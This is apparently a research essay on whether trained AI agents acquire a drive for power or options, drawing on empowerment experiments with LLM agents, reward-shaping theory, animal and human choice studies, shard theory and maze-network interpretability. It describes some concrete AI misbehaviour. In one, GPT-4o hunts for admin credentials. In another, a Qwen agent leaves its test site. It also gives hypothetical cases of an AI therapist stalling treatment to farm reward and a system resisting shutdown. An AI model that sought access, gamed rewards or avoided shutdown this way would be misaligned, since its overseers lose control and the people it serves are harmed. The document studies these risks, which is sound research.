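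In a text version of a grid world, instructing the model to reason before acting raised effective empowerment from 0.01 to 0.19 bits, and the agent's average reward also rose. On a set of web-browsing tasks, effective empowerment and average reward were strongly correlated across four language models in three of the four kinds of task (0.83 to 0.94). These results fit premise 1, since agents with more control over their environment also tended to get more reward.

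In the shopping tasks, however, more empowerment did not go with more reward, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices. One Qwen model scored high on empowerment in the Reddit tasks but did badly at them. In 40.6% of its runs, it left the test site for outside pages, mostly on the real Reddit, which gave it many new places to go but didn't help with the task. In a customer-service test where every model did poorly, smaller models got higher empowerment scores by making invalid requests, because different mistakes produced different error messages. Song and colleagues add that more options are not always better, since one good job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

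They also tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password before it could do its work. The benchmark gave no reward for logging in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The empowerment estimate averaged 0.154 bits when the agent typed a valid password and −0.112 when it typed an invalid one. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. The measure could be useful for monitoring agents, because nobody had to specify in advance that passwords matter. But the agent needed to log in to do its assigned tasks, so the result doesn't show whether it sought access for its own sake.

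### Options that never pay

An example with four corridors shows the difference between empowerment and learned value. The agent must enter a room at the end of each corridor, and it has already learned how much reward each room gives.

| What the corridor leads to | Empowerment in bits | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| A choice of ten empty rooms | 3.32 | 0 |
| One room that pays 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A choice of ten rooms, one of which pays 1 | 3.32 | 1 |
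| A trapdoor to one of those ten rooms at random | 0 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximises empowerment is indifferent between the first corridor and the third, and prefers both to a single room with a guaranteed reward. An agent that learns from reward prefers the single room to the first corridor. It might overvalue the empty rooms for a while if choices had paid off in other mazes, but its estimate would fall towards zero as it kept visiting them. The empowerment agent's estimate would stay at 3.32 bits, because its reward is having the choice, and it receives that reward every time.

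In a useless-means test, we could calculate how much task reward such an agent would give up for empowerment. If it receives 0.1 for every bit of empowerment on top of its task reward, an open closet door adds 0.26 to its reward on each step, so it should give up as much as 0.26 of task reward per step to keep the door open.

These experiments are not evidence that ordinary training produces a context-free want, because the designers put the want into the reward, much as the search for a useful reward in Key-Box did with keys. In an agent trained only on its tasks, the want would have to come from value spreading too far, as premises 2 to 5 describe, and these experiments do not test those premises.

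### What a small bonus can cost

Designers often reward useful intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster. But a three-state example from Marklund and colleagues shows that even a small reward of this kind can lead to very poor results, because the agent can get stuck in an undesirable intermediate state on the way to its goal.

In the earlier example, with a prize of 20 and an average wait of 50 steps, the agent could be given a substitute reward that mixes true reward with optimal value. Under the conditions that Marklund and colleagues derive, it still behaves perfectly as long as optimal value makes up less than about 7% of the mixture. Above that threshold, its true reward drops abruptly from 0.37 to −1 a step. If the prize and the wait are both ten times as large, the threshold is only 0.7%. A designer who tested a share just below the threshold would see no sign of trouble.

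A bonus for empowerment can have the same effect. In the intermediate state, the agent can choose whether to stay or move on, which gives it 1 bit of one-step empowerment. It has almost no control over when the wait ends, and it can't stay at the goal, so a bonus of 1.5 per bit goes almost entirely to the intermediate state. Staying there now gives a reward of 0.5 a step, while a full round averages 0.41, so the agent never leaves.

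Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable to this. First, states with high reward are hard to revisit. Second, some states with high value but poor reward are easy to revisit or stay in. They prove the result only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work. But many tasks that use up options seem to have both properties. For example, someone can keep savings indefinitely, while buying a house with them is rewarding but hard to repeat.

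They illustrate the danger with an imagined AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A therapist may start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, then slowly lengthen the time. If the AI earns reward for each short success, and curing the patient ends the treatment, it earns the most by never going beyond the first minute. In another of their cases, the human wants the system to shut down, but a system rewarded for steps towards shutdown has a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

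Developers can reward an agent for options and control without intending to. They often learn a reward function by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. People tend to favour a clip that ends in a promising position, but a common method treats the choice as if it depended only on the reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of single steps, this method can learn the value function instead of the reward function. In the three-state example, the agent then gets stuck even if the prize is as small as 1.03.

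There is a safer way to reward a means, which is to pay for changes in it. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a bonus of the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leaves the best behaviour unchanged, where $\Phi$ can be any score for situations. Mohamed and Rezende suggest using empowerment as this score. Ignoring delay, the agent in the closet would then earn 2.58 bits when the door opened and pay back 2.58 when it closed. Keeping the door open would earn it nothing more.

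## Do animals and people value choice and money for their own sake?

Agents that maximise empowerment seek options because their designers reward them for it. But pigeons and people often prefer a path that offers a choice even when choosing brings no extra reward. People seem to value money in a similar way. In both cases, the learner may have come to value a means for its own sake. Psychologists have several rival explanations for these preferences.

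### Free choice in animals

The standard experiment has two stages. The subject first picks one of two paths. One leads to several options, from which the subject then chooses, and the other leads to a single option imposed by the experimenter. Both paths give the same reward, so a subject that cares only about the reward should have no preference between them.

In the pigeon version, the bird faces two lit keys. Pecking either one occasionally opens a second stage, where pecks on other keys can earn food. The share of first-stage pecks on each key measures the bird's preference, so a bird with no preference divides its pecks evenly.

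Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, found that pigeons preferred free choice to forced choice. But a free-choice path can differ from a forced one in other ways, such as having more lights. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, removed this difference by ending both paths with four lit keys. Only pecks on green keys produced food, and only once a fixed time had passed. The free path had three green keys and one red, while the forced path had one green and three red, so both had two colours and one odd key out. The pigeons still consistently preferred the free path.

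Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005), in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, point out that in earlier studies the preference for free choice didn't reliably grow with the number of usable keys. They give this as a reason to doubt that three green keys were preferred to one because each key was attractive in itself.

They also tested an option that the birds had no use for. They compare this to a diner who almost always orders seafood choosing between a seafood restaurant and one that also serves meat. Five pigeons learned that a green key gave food after 20 seconds, a yellow key after 40 seconds and a red key never. The free path then offered green and yellow, and the forced path offered green and red. The second stage ended with the first delivery of food, so a bird that pecked green did not need yellow. The birds hardly touched the yellow key, and all their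 food came from the green one. Even so, their first-stage pecks shifted towards the free path.

The shift was small. A typical bird might give the free path 52.5% of its pecks, about what we would expect if that path delivered food 52.5 times an hour and the other 47.5 times. Preference moved in the expected direction in ten of twelve changes of condition. If each change were a coin toss, a result at least this good would happen about 2% of the time, but the twelve changes came from only five birds, and one bird's preference soon faded. The yellow key had also earned food on its own during training, while the red one never had, so the birds may have liked seeing the yellow key without valuing choice itself.

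Hens show a similar preference. In the thesis *Choosing to Choose*, Goldsmith (2013) found that they preferred a path with two usable keys to a path with one. The preference was weaker in two later experiments, the first of which was designed to make the hens enter both paths equally often.

In 2014 Bonnie Perdue and colleagues gave capuchin and rhesus monkeys computer tasks. The monkeys could pick the order of the tasks or let the computer assign it, and the amount of work was the same either way. With enough experience, all of them preferred picking the order to getting a random one. When the computer used an order that the monkey had picked earlier, only some monkeys still preferred to pick, and less strongly. So the monkeys preferred picking partly because it got them an order they liked, but for some monkeys that doesn't fully explain it.

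### What people give up for a choice

In *The lure of choice*, Bown, Read and Summers (2002) asked people to choose between a single item and a pair of items, from which they would later pick one. People were more likely to end up with an item if it was offered as part of the pair than if it was offered alone. This happened even when the other item in the pair was plainly worse, such as a gamble with the same chance of winning but a smaller prize.

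They found the same effect in a four-door version of the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of four doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other three to show it is empty. The contestant's door still has a 1/4 chance of hiding the prize, so the two remaining doors have a 3/8 chance each. The contestant should therefore switch, and the odds are the same whether they name a new door at once or decide to switch first and pick the door afterwards. But people switched more often when they could do it in two steps.

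Savage (2024) reports in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon* that nobody had directly replicated these experiments by early 2024. Chan and Feldman planned to repeat them with about 1,000 people and to count the replication as successful if at least three of the four scenarios gave a result in the same direction as the original.

Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, showed people cues that signaled whether they were about to get a choice. The payoffs were the same either way. People liked the cues for choice more, and expecting a choice increased activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in motivation. This is evidence that the cues had gained value, but people didn't have to give anything up for the cues they liked.

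People also pay for control. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) found that people kept control of their own payoffs more often than would have earned them the most money. Overconfidence didn't explain this, because the researchers asked participants how good they thought they were at the task and accounted for their answers. The participants also seemed to know they were giving up money.

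*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) measured more precisely how much reward people would give up to choose for themselves. On the free path, people chose between two abstract images, one of which usually paid better. On the forced path, the computer always picked the same image for them. People first practised both paths until they knew which images paid. The two experiments had 58 and 36 participants.

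| Experiment | Chance of reward, better free image | Chance of reward, forced image | Free path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 62% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 39% |

The third row comes close to a useless-means test. The forced path always gave a reward, so having a choice couldn't improve the result but could lead to a mistake. People made few mistakes, but these lowered the reward rate on the free path to 98.9%.

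In the second experiment, Munuera and colleagues estimate that the average person would be indifferent between choosing and being forced if the forced image gave a reward 88% of the time. People were thus willing to give up about 0.13 of a reward per trial to choose for themselves. However, the rewards were pictures of a euro sign, and no single picture was worth a fixed sum. Participants received 40 euros for taking part and had been told that 10 of those depended on performing well. Munuera and colleagues expect that large enough real payments would remove the preference for choosing in most people.

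### A history in which choosing paid

Some explanations fail because the preference persists when people have nothing left to learn. Curiosity should fade once people know what every image pays, but the preference in the third row of the table stayed constant throughout the test. A Q-learner's bias towards rooms with more doors cannot explain the preference either, because the learner soon has an accurate estimate for an image that always pays.

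Another explanation closely matches the five premises. People and animals with a choice can take whatever they want most at that moment, so over a lifetime, having a choice is associated with better results. Value then spreads from the results to the choice itself, and remains when an experimenter makes the choice useless.

In *Effects of a History of Differential Reinforcement on Preference for Choice*, Karsina, Thompson and Rodriguez tested in the laboratory whether rewarding people for choosing makes them prefer choice. Seven students played a game of chance in which they could either pick any three of eight numbers or only choose the order of three numbers that the computer had picked. At first, none of them consistently preferred the free choice, and some preferred the restricted one. After the experimenters rewarded them for selecting the free choice, the students selected it more often,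 even in later sessions when it no longer had any advantage. The change was large and lasting in five of the seven.

So a history of reward is enough to create a preference for choice that persists after choice stops being useful. But the students lost nothing by continuing to prefer free choice, so even a weak habit could have sustained it. The result also doesn't show whether the preferences people bring to the laboratory arose in the same way. *Choice versus no choice* reviews 22 such experiments that measured preference, most of which used likely rewards as the options.

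Catania and colleagues think past learning can't easily explain their pigeons' preference for choice, because a bird that has learned that options are useful should prefer four keys to two. The doors example suggests that this objection is weak. If the best of $n$ doors is worth $n/(n+1)$, a second door adds 0.17, a third adds 0.08 and a fourth adds 0.05. If a second key shifts a pigeon's pecks by only a few percentage points, the smaller effect of a third or fourth would be very hard to detect.

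Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, tested the idea in people. Participants repeatedly opened one of two boxes on a screen, 50 times choosing the box themselves and 50 times opening the one the computer selected. The sequence of points they won was the same in both conditions. When asked which condition they would like to repeat, 83% of the 163 participants preferred to choose for themselves. They didn't think they had won more that way, but they had enjoyed it more, and the difference in enjoyment helped predict their preference.

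Other participants only read a description of the task. Of the 199 who believed they were about to do it, 73% preferred to choose. Shoval and colleagues argue that if the preference came from a lifetime of learning, 50 more choices should have made almost no difference. They conclude that the act of choosing is itself rewarding. That reward may explain the extra ten percentage points, but most people preferred to choose even without recent practice at the task. Doing a task may also bring out a learned preference more strongly than reading about it does.

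Another experiment by Shoval and colleagues fits either explanation. While remembering their previous score, some participants chose boxes as they liked and others had to choose as randomly as possible. Afterwards, 68% of the first group preferred to choose again, compared with 45% of the second. Choosing at random might be less enjoyable, or people might value it less because they have learned that it seldom gets them what they want.

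### Evolution, learning rates and control

Evolution could produce the same preference without any learning. If animals that kept their options open left more offspring, their descendants might enjoy having a choice from birth. Catania and Sagvolden think this is possible, and Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010), in *Born to Choose*, argue that the need to feel in control is probably biological. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* combines evolution and learning, suggesting that people may start with a liking for choice that grows each time their own action gets them what they wanted.

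Only a learned preference supports the five premises. An evolved preference is more like the result of the Key-Box search, which built a means into the reward. An experiment could separate the two by raising some animals where they could often choose but choosing never improved the outcome, and others where it did. An evolved preference should appear in both groups. Karsina and colleagues showed that training can change the preference, but their students already had about twenty years of experience with choices.

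A third possibility is that people learn more from good results when they chose the action themselves. The neuroscientists Jeffrey Cockburn, Anne Collins and Michael Frank proposed this in 2014. They suggest that the brain strengthens the learning signal after a freely chosen action to credit the right action, and that the preference for choice is a by-product. Brown University (2014) gives the example of a friend who raves about a film he chose but is less keen on an equally good one that you chose.

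A simple version of this idea makes a testable prediction. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, and the learner uses a rate $\alpha_+$ after good surprises and $\alpha_-$ after bad ones. Its estimate $V$ settles where the average upward and downward changes cancel:

$$p\,\alpha_+(1-V) = (1-p)\,\alpha_-V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{p\,\alpha_+}{p\,\alpha_+ + (1-p)\,\alpha_-}.$$

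If good surprises count double for chosen actions and both kinds count equally for imposed ones, the estimates are:

| Chance of reward | Estimate if imposed | Estimate if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The difference disappears when the reward is certain, because there are no bad surprises to undercount. A faster learning rate could still favour the chosen option for a while, but the preference should then fade. In the experiment by Munuera and colleagues, 66% of choices still favoured the free path when reward was certain, and the preference didn't fade, so amplified learning of this simple kind is not enough to explain it.

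A fixed bonus for rewards that people choose themselves fits better. A model with such a bonus best described 33 of the 41 participants in the first experiment who preferred the free path overall. If a reward is worth 1 and the bonus is $b$, someone who always picks the better image is indifferent when $0.75(1+b) = 0.88$, which makes $b$ about 0.17. The bonus doesn't explain where the preference came from, so learning and evolution both remain possible. Munuera and colleagues warn that more complicated versions of the two models are hard to tell apart.

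What people value might instead be the ability to produce different results. In 2016 Prachi Mistry and Mimi Liljeholm measured this with instrumental divergence, which is how much the likely outcomes of the available actions differ. For two actions with outcome distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, it is

$$D = H\!\left(\frac{P_1+P_2}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P_1)+H(P_2)}{2},$$

where $H$ is entropy. This is the mutual information in the formula for empowerment if the agent takes each action half the time.

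For example, suppose one slot machine pays out a blue token 70% of the time and a red one otherwise, and a second does the reverse. The divergence is 0.12 bits. If both machines pay out each colour half the time, the divergence is 0. A person who plays both machines equally gets the same mix of tokens in either case, but only the first pair lets them get more blue tokens if they want to.

Mistry and Liljeholm found that people preferred pairs of actions with high divergence even when expected winnings and the unpredictability of the outcomes were the same. People could choose between two actions in both cases, so the act of choosing can't explain the preference. But the result doesn't show that they valued control for its own sake. If the tokens might change in value, people have good reason to prefer the machines that let them adjust, for the same reason Kreps's diners prefer a longer menu.

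In a third experiment by Munuera and colleagues, with the same 36 people as the second, every image gave a reward 75% of the time, so no choice could affect the reward. On the forced path, the computer now picked one of two images at random. People still chose the free path 69% of the time, although the forced path offered at least as much variety. The computer then sometimes swapped the image a person had picked for the other one. With swaps on 15% and 30% of trials, the preference for the free path fell by only 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points, which could have been chance. But people were less likely to return to the free path after a trial on the forced one when swaps were more common.

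People in this experiment acted as if their choices mattered. When their pick went through unchanged, they tended to repeat it if it had been rewarded and to switch if it hadn't. They may therefore have preferred the free path because they wrongly expected it to help, rather than because they had a context-free want for choice.

Shoval and colleagues removed the expectation more completely in their last experiment. Opening a box revealed a number for a simple arithmetic question, and participants had no reason to care which number they got. Only 11 of 21 preferred to choose the box themselves. With so few people, the true share could be from about 29% to 76%, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate preference. But it suggests that people want a choice mainly when they care about the result.

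### When people avoid choosing

Some people in experiments by Munuera and colleagues were put off by the possibility of choosing badly. For 28% of participants in the first experiment, the best model gave weight to both images, not just the better one. These people chose the free path less often as the gap between the images grew, even though they rarely or never picked the worse image.

Pigeons can also avoid a choice. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research, describes a 1981 experiment in which pigeons almost always took a path to one fixed amount of food over a path to a choice between two amounts, one of them apparently tiny. Similarly, adding door B to the room with door A lowered the return of an agent that sometimes chose at random.

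Having many options can attract people but also make it harder for them to decide. In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting stall in a grocery shop with either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller display.

This effect, known as choice overload, has been hard to reproduce. Research Live's *New frontiers* reports that a 2008 attempt in a German supermarket found that the number of jams made no difference. *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, a dissertation, describes three replications with a total of 850 people, none of which found the effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, although individual results varied widely. A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues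 found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult or people didn't know what they wanted.

People also put off choosing when the options are closely matched. Dhar studied this in seven experiments in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, based on the idea that people delay when they are unsure of their preferences and no option is clearly best. In the arithmetic task, by contrast, people were indifferent because they didn't care which box they opened. Someone who cares about the result but can't tell which option is better has to work at the decision and may regret it.

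People sometimes accept a disadvantage to remove their own options. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported on a class in which students set their own binding deadlines for three papers and lost 1% of the grade for each day late. A student could have made every paper due on the last day of term and still handed them in early, but most set earlier deadlines. They presumably expected to put off the work if they could. The option to delay can harm people who expect to misuse it, though it wouldn't harm someone who always acts well.

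These cases count against a general desire for options for their own sake. They are consistent with a learned preference that depends on how useful options have been in similar situations, but also with an evolved liking for choice that drawbacks can outweigh.

### Tokens and money

Psychologists call food a primary reinforcer for a hungry animal because it strengthens behaviour without training. A conditioned reinforcer, such as a sound that regularly comes before food, gains this effect by association. A generalized conditioned reinforcer has been associated with many different rewards. Money is the usual example, and experiments use tokens that can buy several things.

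B. F. Skinner, who studied how reward shapes behaviour, argued in 1953 that generalized reinforcers eventually work even when the original rewards no longer follow. His examples included a miser who would rather starve than part with money, and people who enjoy the submission of others but make no use of it. His claim is very close to the conclusion of the five premises, but he supported it with familiar examples rather than experiments.

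One way to test whether animals and people value a reward for its own sake is to satisfy the appetite behind it. A reward usually loses some of its effect after someone has had plenty of it. As Goldsmith recounts, Vollmer and Iwata found in 1991 that food, music and praise all motivated adults with intellectual disabilities less after they had just had a lot of them. Variety slows this decline. In another study Goldsmith describes, rats pressing a lever for food slowed down more steeply when their rewards were less varied.

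A token that buys several things should hold its value better than a token that buys only one. In 2008, Christine Moher and colleagues found this in a small study of young people who worked for tokens. Tokens linked to a single food lost much of their effect once the participants had eaten plenty of that food, while tokens linked to several rewards were less affected.

This is just what one would expect if the tokens were purely a means. Suppose that food is worth 1 to a hungry animal and water is worth 0.8 to a thirsty one, and that a token buys either. The token is worth the larger of the two values:

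| Animal's state | Food token | Water token | Token for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Thirsty only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After a large meal, the animal has no immediate use for a food token but can still exchange a general token for water. Even when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, it may benefit from saving the general token for tomorrow. A test of whether the animal wants tokens for themselves must therefore remove every use, including future ones, for instance by making the tokens expire before the animal gets hungry or thirsty again.

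Animals notice what tokens can buy. In the 1930s John Wolfe trained chimpanzees to work for tokens, and they learned to prefer those that bought more food and to ignore worthless ones. They tended to choose tokens for water when thirsty and tokens for food when hungry. In 2015 Lavinia Tan and Timothy Hackenberg let pigeons earn tokens for food, for water or for either. As tokens took more pecks to earn, the pigeons worked hardest for food tokens, then for general tokens and least for water tokens. Although general tokens could be exchanged for more things, they weren't more attractive than tokens for the reward the pigeons wanted most.

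A 2005 experiment with rats is harder for the instrumental view to explain. John Parkinson and colleagues trained rats to associate a signal with a reward, then made the reward unappealing. The rats still learned a new response that produced only the signal, even though the reward it had predicted had lost its value.

Temporal-difference learning can explain why the signal still attracted the rats without assuming that they want it permanently. If a chest becomes worthless after its value has spread to the key, the key's estimated value stays high until the agent goes from key to chest again and finds nothing. The rats had learned that the reward was bad, but they had not yet experienced the signal leading to the bad reward. If this explanation is right, the signal should lose its attraction after they experience that sequence.

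This kind of correction seldom happens with money, because money hardly ever stops being useful. In 2006 Stephen Lea and Paul Webley contrasted two accounts of why people want it. The first treats money as a tool that people want only for what it buys. In the second, money acts more like a drug, affecting motivation without providing the benefit that the motivation evolved to secure. They argued that the tool account can't explain everything people do with money. But a person who keeps saving after reaching a comfortable income may still be preparing for illness, old age or their children's needs, so separating the two accounts requires experiments in which people earn things they can never use.

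## Do trained agents acquire one drive for power or many habits tied to contexts?

Someone who keeps saving money they will never spend may want money in general, or they may have several habits, such as avoiding restaurants and banking every bonus, that each began for its own reason. Similarly, a trained agent that gathers keys in one game and coins in another may have one drive for resources or two separate habits. We should expect it to gather kinds of resource it has never seen before if it has the general drive, but not if it has only the two habits.

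If the value estimate shapes what the agent does (premise 4), one estimate that overrates resources would affect every choice. This supports the idea of a single drive, but agents don't always act on their estimates.

### When actor and critic disagree

Langosco and colleagues found a clear case in CoinRun, where the coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference.

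They then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far.

The actor and critic can disagree because the agent doesn't consult the critic when it acts. During training, the critic helps to judge each action after the agent has taken it. In the simplest version, training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage:

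$$A = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose the agent steps right, from a spot worth 6 to one worth 7. Ignoring delay, the advantage is 1, so moving right becomes more likely. A step through the wall, from a spot worth 10 to one worth 4, would have an advantage of −6, but no such step occurred in training. Deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behavior.

The 114 cases show that we can't infer an agent's goal from its critic, but they don't show that the actor had no goal, since "move right" describes all of them. A critic might assign high value to useless keys while the actor ignores them, or assign no value to them while the actor keeps collecting them. Leela Chess Zero's value and move outputs disagreed in a similar way.

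### Training without a critic

Some current training of language models has no critic at all. In group relative policy optimization, which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer gets a reward. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

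If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the choices in the correct answers more likely. This method doesn't require the model to estimate future reward, so a general want would have to form in the policy itself.

The linear example of shared and local weights suggests how that could happen. Suppose the log-odds of fetching a resource in context $i$ are $s + c_i$, where $s$ is the shared weight and $c_i$ is the local one. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of fetching the resource and leaving it. Reward for fetching in context $i$ raises $s$ and $c_i$ equally, so if all weights start at zero, $s$ again supplies $N/(N+1)$ of the total after training in $N$ contexts. An agent that fetches the resource 99% of the time in each of four training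 contexts would fetch it 97.5% of the time in a fifth, where only $s$ has been trained.

However, policies and value estimates respond differently to useless resources. A critic learns that a useless key is worth nothing because no reward follows, but a policy learns only from differences in reward between actions. If fetching a useless key and leaving it earn the same reward, training doesn't change the habit on average, and the agent keeps fetching the key 97.5% of the time.

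If fetching the key lowers the reward, the policy can learn to stop. Even a tiny penalty may be enough in group relative policy optimization. If half the answers in a group earn 1 and the other half earn 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1, the same as rewards of 1 and 0 would give. So a developer who wants to prevent useless hoarding should include training tasks where hoarding lowers the reward, not just tasks where it doesn't help.

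### Shard theory

Shard theory is a more general account of how reward changes a policy. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it as an explanation of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the research centre CHAI, gives the example of someone who enjoys seeing a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time this creates a shard, an influence that is active only in some contexts.

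Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, explains the process with a baby whose random movements bring a red lollipop to its mouth. The reward makes whatever the baby's brain was computing just beforehand more likely to run again when the input is similar, such as when a red disk is in the middle of the baby's view. If crying sometimes brings a lollipop into view, crying and reaching can combine into a longer routine that starts in more situations.

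In the key maze, reward could produce a shard for yellow, key-shaped things. A shard for resources in general could form only if premise 2 is true.

Udell also predicts that simple agents trained on a mixture of tasks will acquire many stand-ins for reward, including every one they can represent that earned them some extra reward in training. A general drive for power could be among them, and Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking implies that it may well be. But it would have to compete with many narrower influences.

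Beren Millidge, who draws on neuroscience and machine learning, takes the related view that much reinforcement learning stores behaviours that worked before, without planning towards a goal. These behaviours need not be consistent with one another, but Millidge expects them to be more consistent when training optimises harder and the reward leaves the agent less slack.

For example, an agent might learn in one game to sell an hour of computing time for 2 coins, and in another to buy an hour for 3. Each habit could be sensible in its own game. In a new game that offered both trades, the agent could repeatedly buy an hour and sell it, losing a coin each time. Training would correct this only if it included such games and the lost coins affected the reward.

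Shard theory still has no agreed formal definition of a shard, so it is hard to say what evidence would refute it. Udell thought the theory would probably turn out to be wrong, but that rival accounts of learned values also had little support.

### Two influences in one maze network

Turner and several colleagues looked for such influences in a real network, an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere in later tests, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

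Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the walking distance from the fork to the cheese.

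This dependence on distance could come from a single, consistent trade-off. Suppose an agent values the cheese and the corner at 1 each and discounts each by 10% per step of distance. It would prefer cheese 5 steps away, worth 0.59, to a corner 10 steps away, worth 0.35. If the cheese were 15 steps away, it would be worth only 0.21, and the agent would head for the corner.

But an agent of this kind would care only about the number of steps to the cheese. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance affected the agent's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall attracted the agent more than cheese that was the same number of steps away but further in a straight line. This fits shard theory, which would predict that nearby cheese activates an influence on the agent's choice.

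About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. (A channel here is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze.) Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of the 200 mazes they tried when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

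The researchers could also steer the agent by raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations, which often sent it towards the matching part of the maze. The agent was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, which suggests that the network had other ways of tracking the cheese that they hadn't found.

Mini and colleagues then made one steering vector for the cheese and another for the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, and adding the corner vector made it more likely to go for the corner. Making both changes at once had both effects, so the two influences seem at least partly separate. Oddly, adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it less likely to go for the corner.

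Some of these edits may have changed the network's perception rather than its goals. If you hide a cake, people stop walking towards it, but they like cake as much as before. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as stopping the network from detecting the cheese.

The results count against the assumption in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem that training picks at random among all the goals that fit it. For example, going to the bottom left whenever the cheese is outside its usual block would fit the training mazes perfectly, but the agent instead pursued the cheese and its usual corner, which had both accompanied reward. Neither is a resource, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would have one goal or several for the things that help it get reward.

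More varied training can also add goals without merging them. Brown and Young compared maze agents whose training goals involved different numbers of colours and shapes. Agents trained on more of these features later pursued more of them. A single score for each object predicted most of these agents' choices, so their preferences were mostly consistent. An agent can therefore have many separate values and trade them off consistently without having a broader value that unites them.

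### How separate habits could merge

Habits that start out separate may later combine into one drive. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarians, who begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Similarly, an AI system that valued curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might end up valuing power over the world.

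Ngo thinks that how far an agent's values merge into a single broad one depends on a trade-off between having simple values and keeping existing ones. Neural networks' bias towards simple solutions favours a single broad value, but gradient descent changes a network only slightly at each step, which tends to preserve its existing values.

If Ngo is right, an agent could develop a drive for power that doesn't depend on context late in training, even if premise 3 was false at first. Its value estimate or policy might start with separate entries for keys, coins and computing time, and a general value for power might later replace them. Tests run early in training would then give false reassurance.

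But a system might develop a broad value other than power, such as benevolence if it valued morality and cooperation with other AI systems. Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which a broad value narrows. If a system that values acquiring resources then trains just on tasks where money is the only resource, wanting money earns it as much reward as wanting resources in general. The broader value may then disappear if "money" is simpler for the network to represent.

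A commenter on Ngo's post asked why an agent that values three things would replace them with a fourth that merely summarises them. The commenter thought the agent might use the summary as a shortcut but should keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict, so a capable agent would notice the confusion and revise them. Another commenter thought an agent could settle such conflicts by adding exceptions, as a chess player's rules become more detailed with experience.

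The agent that buys an hour of computing time for 3 coins and sells it for 2 could stop its losses by adopting one price everywhere or by learning an exception for games that offer both trades. Since either change would work, the need to be consistent doesn't by itself produce a single value for resources. Ngo accepts that value systematization is a very speculative idea.

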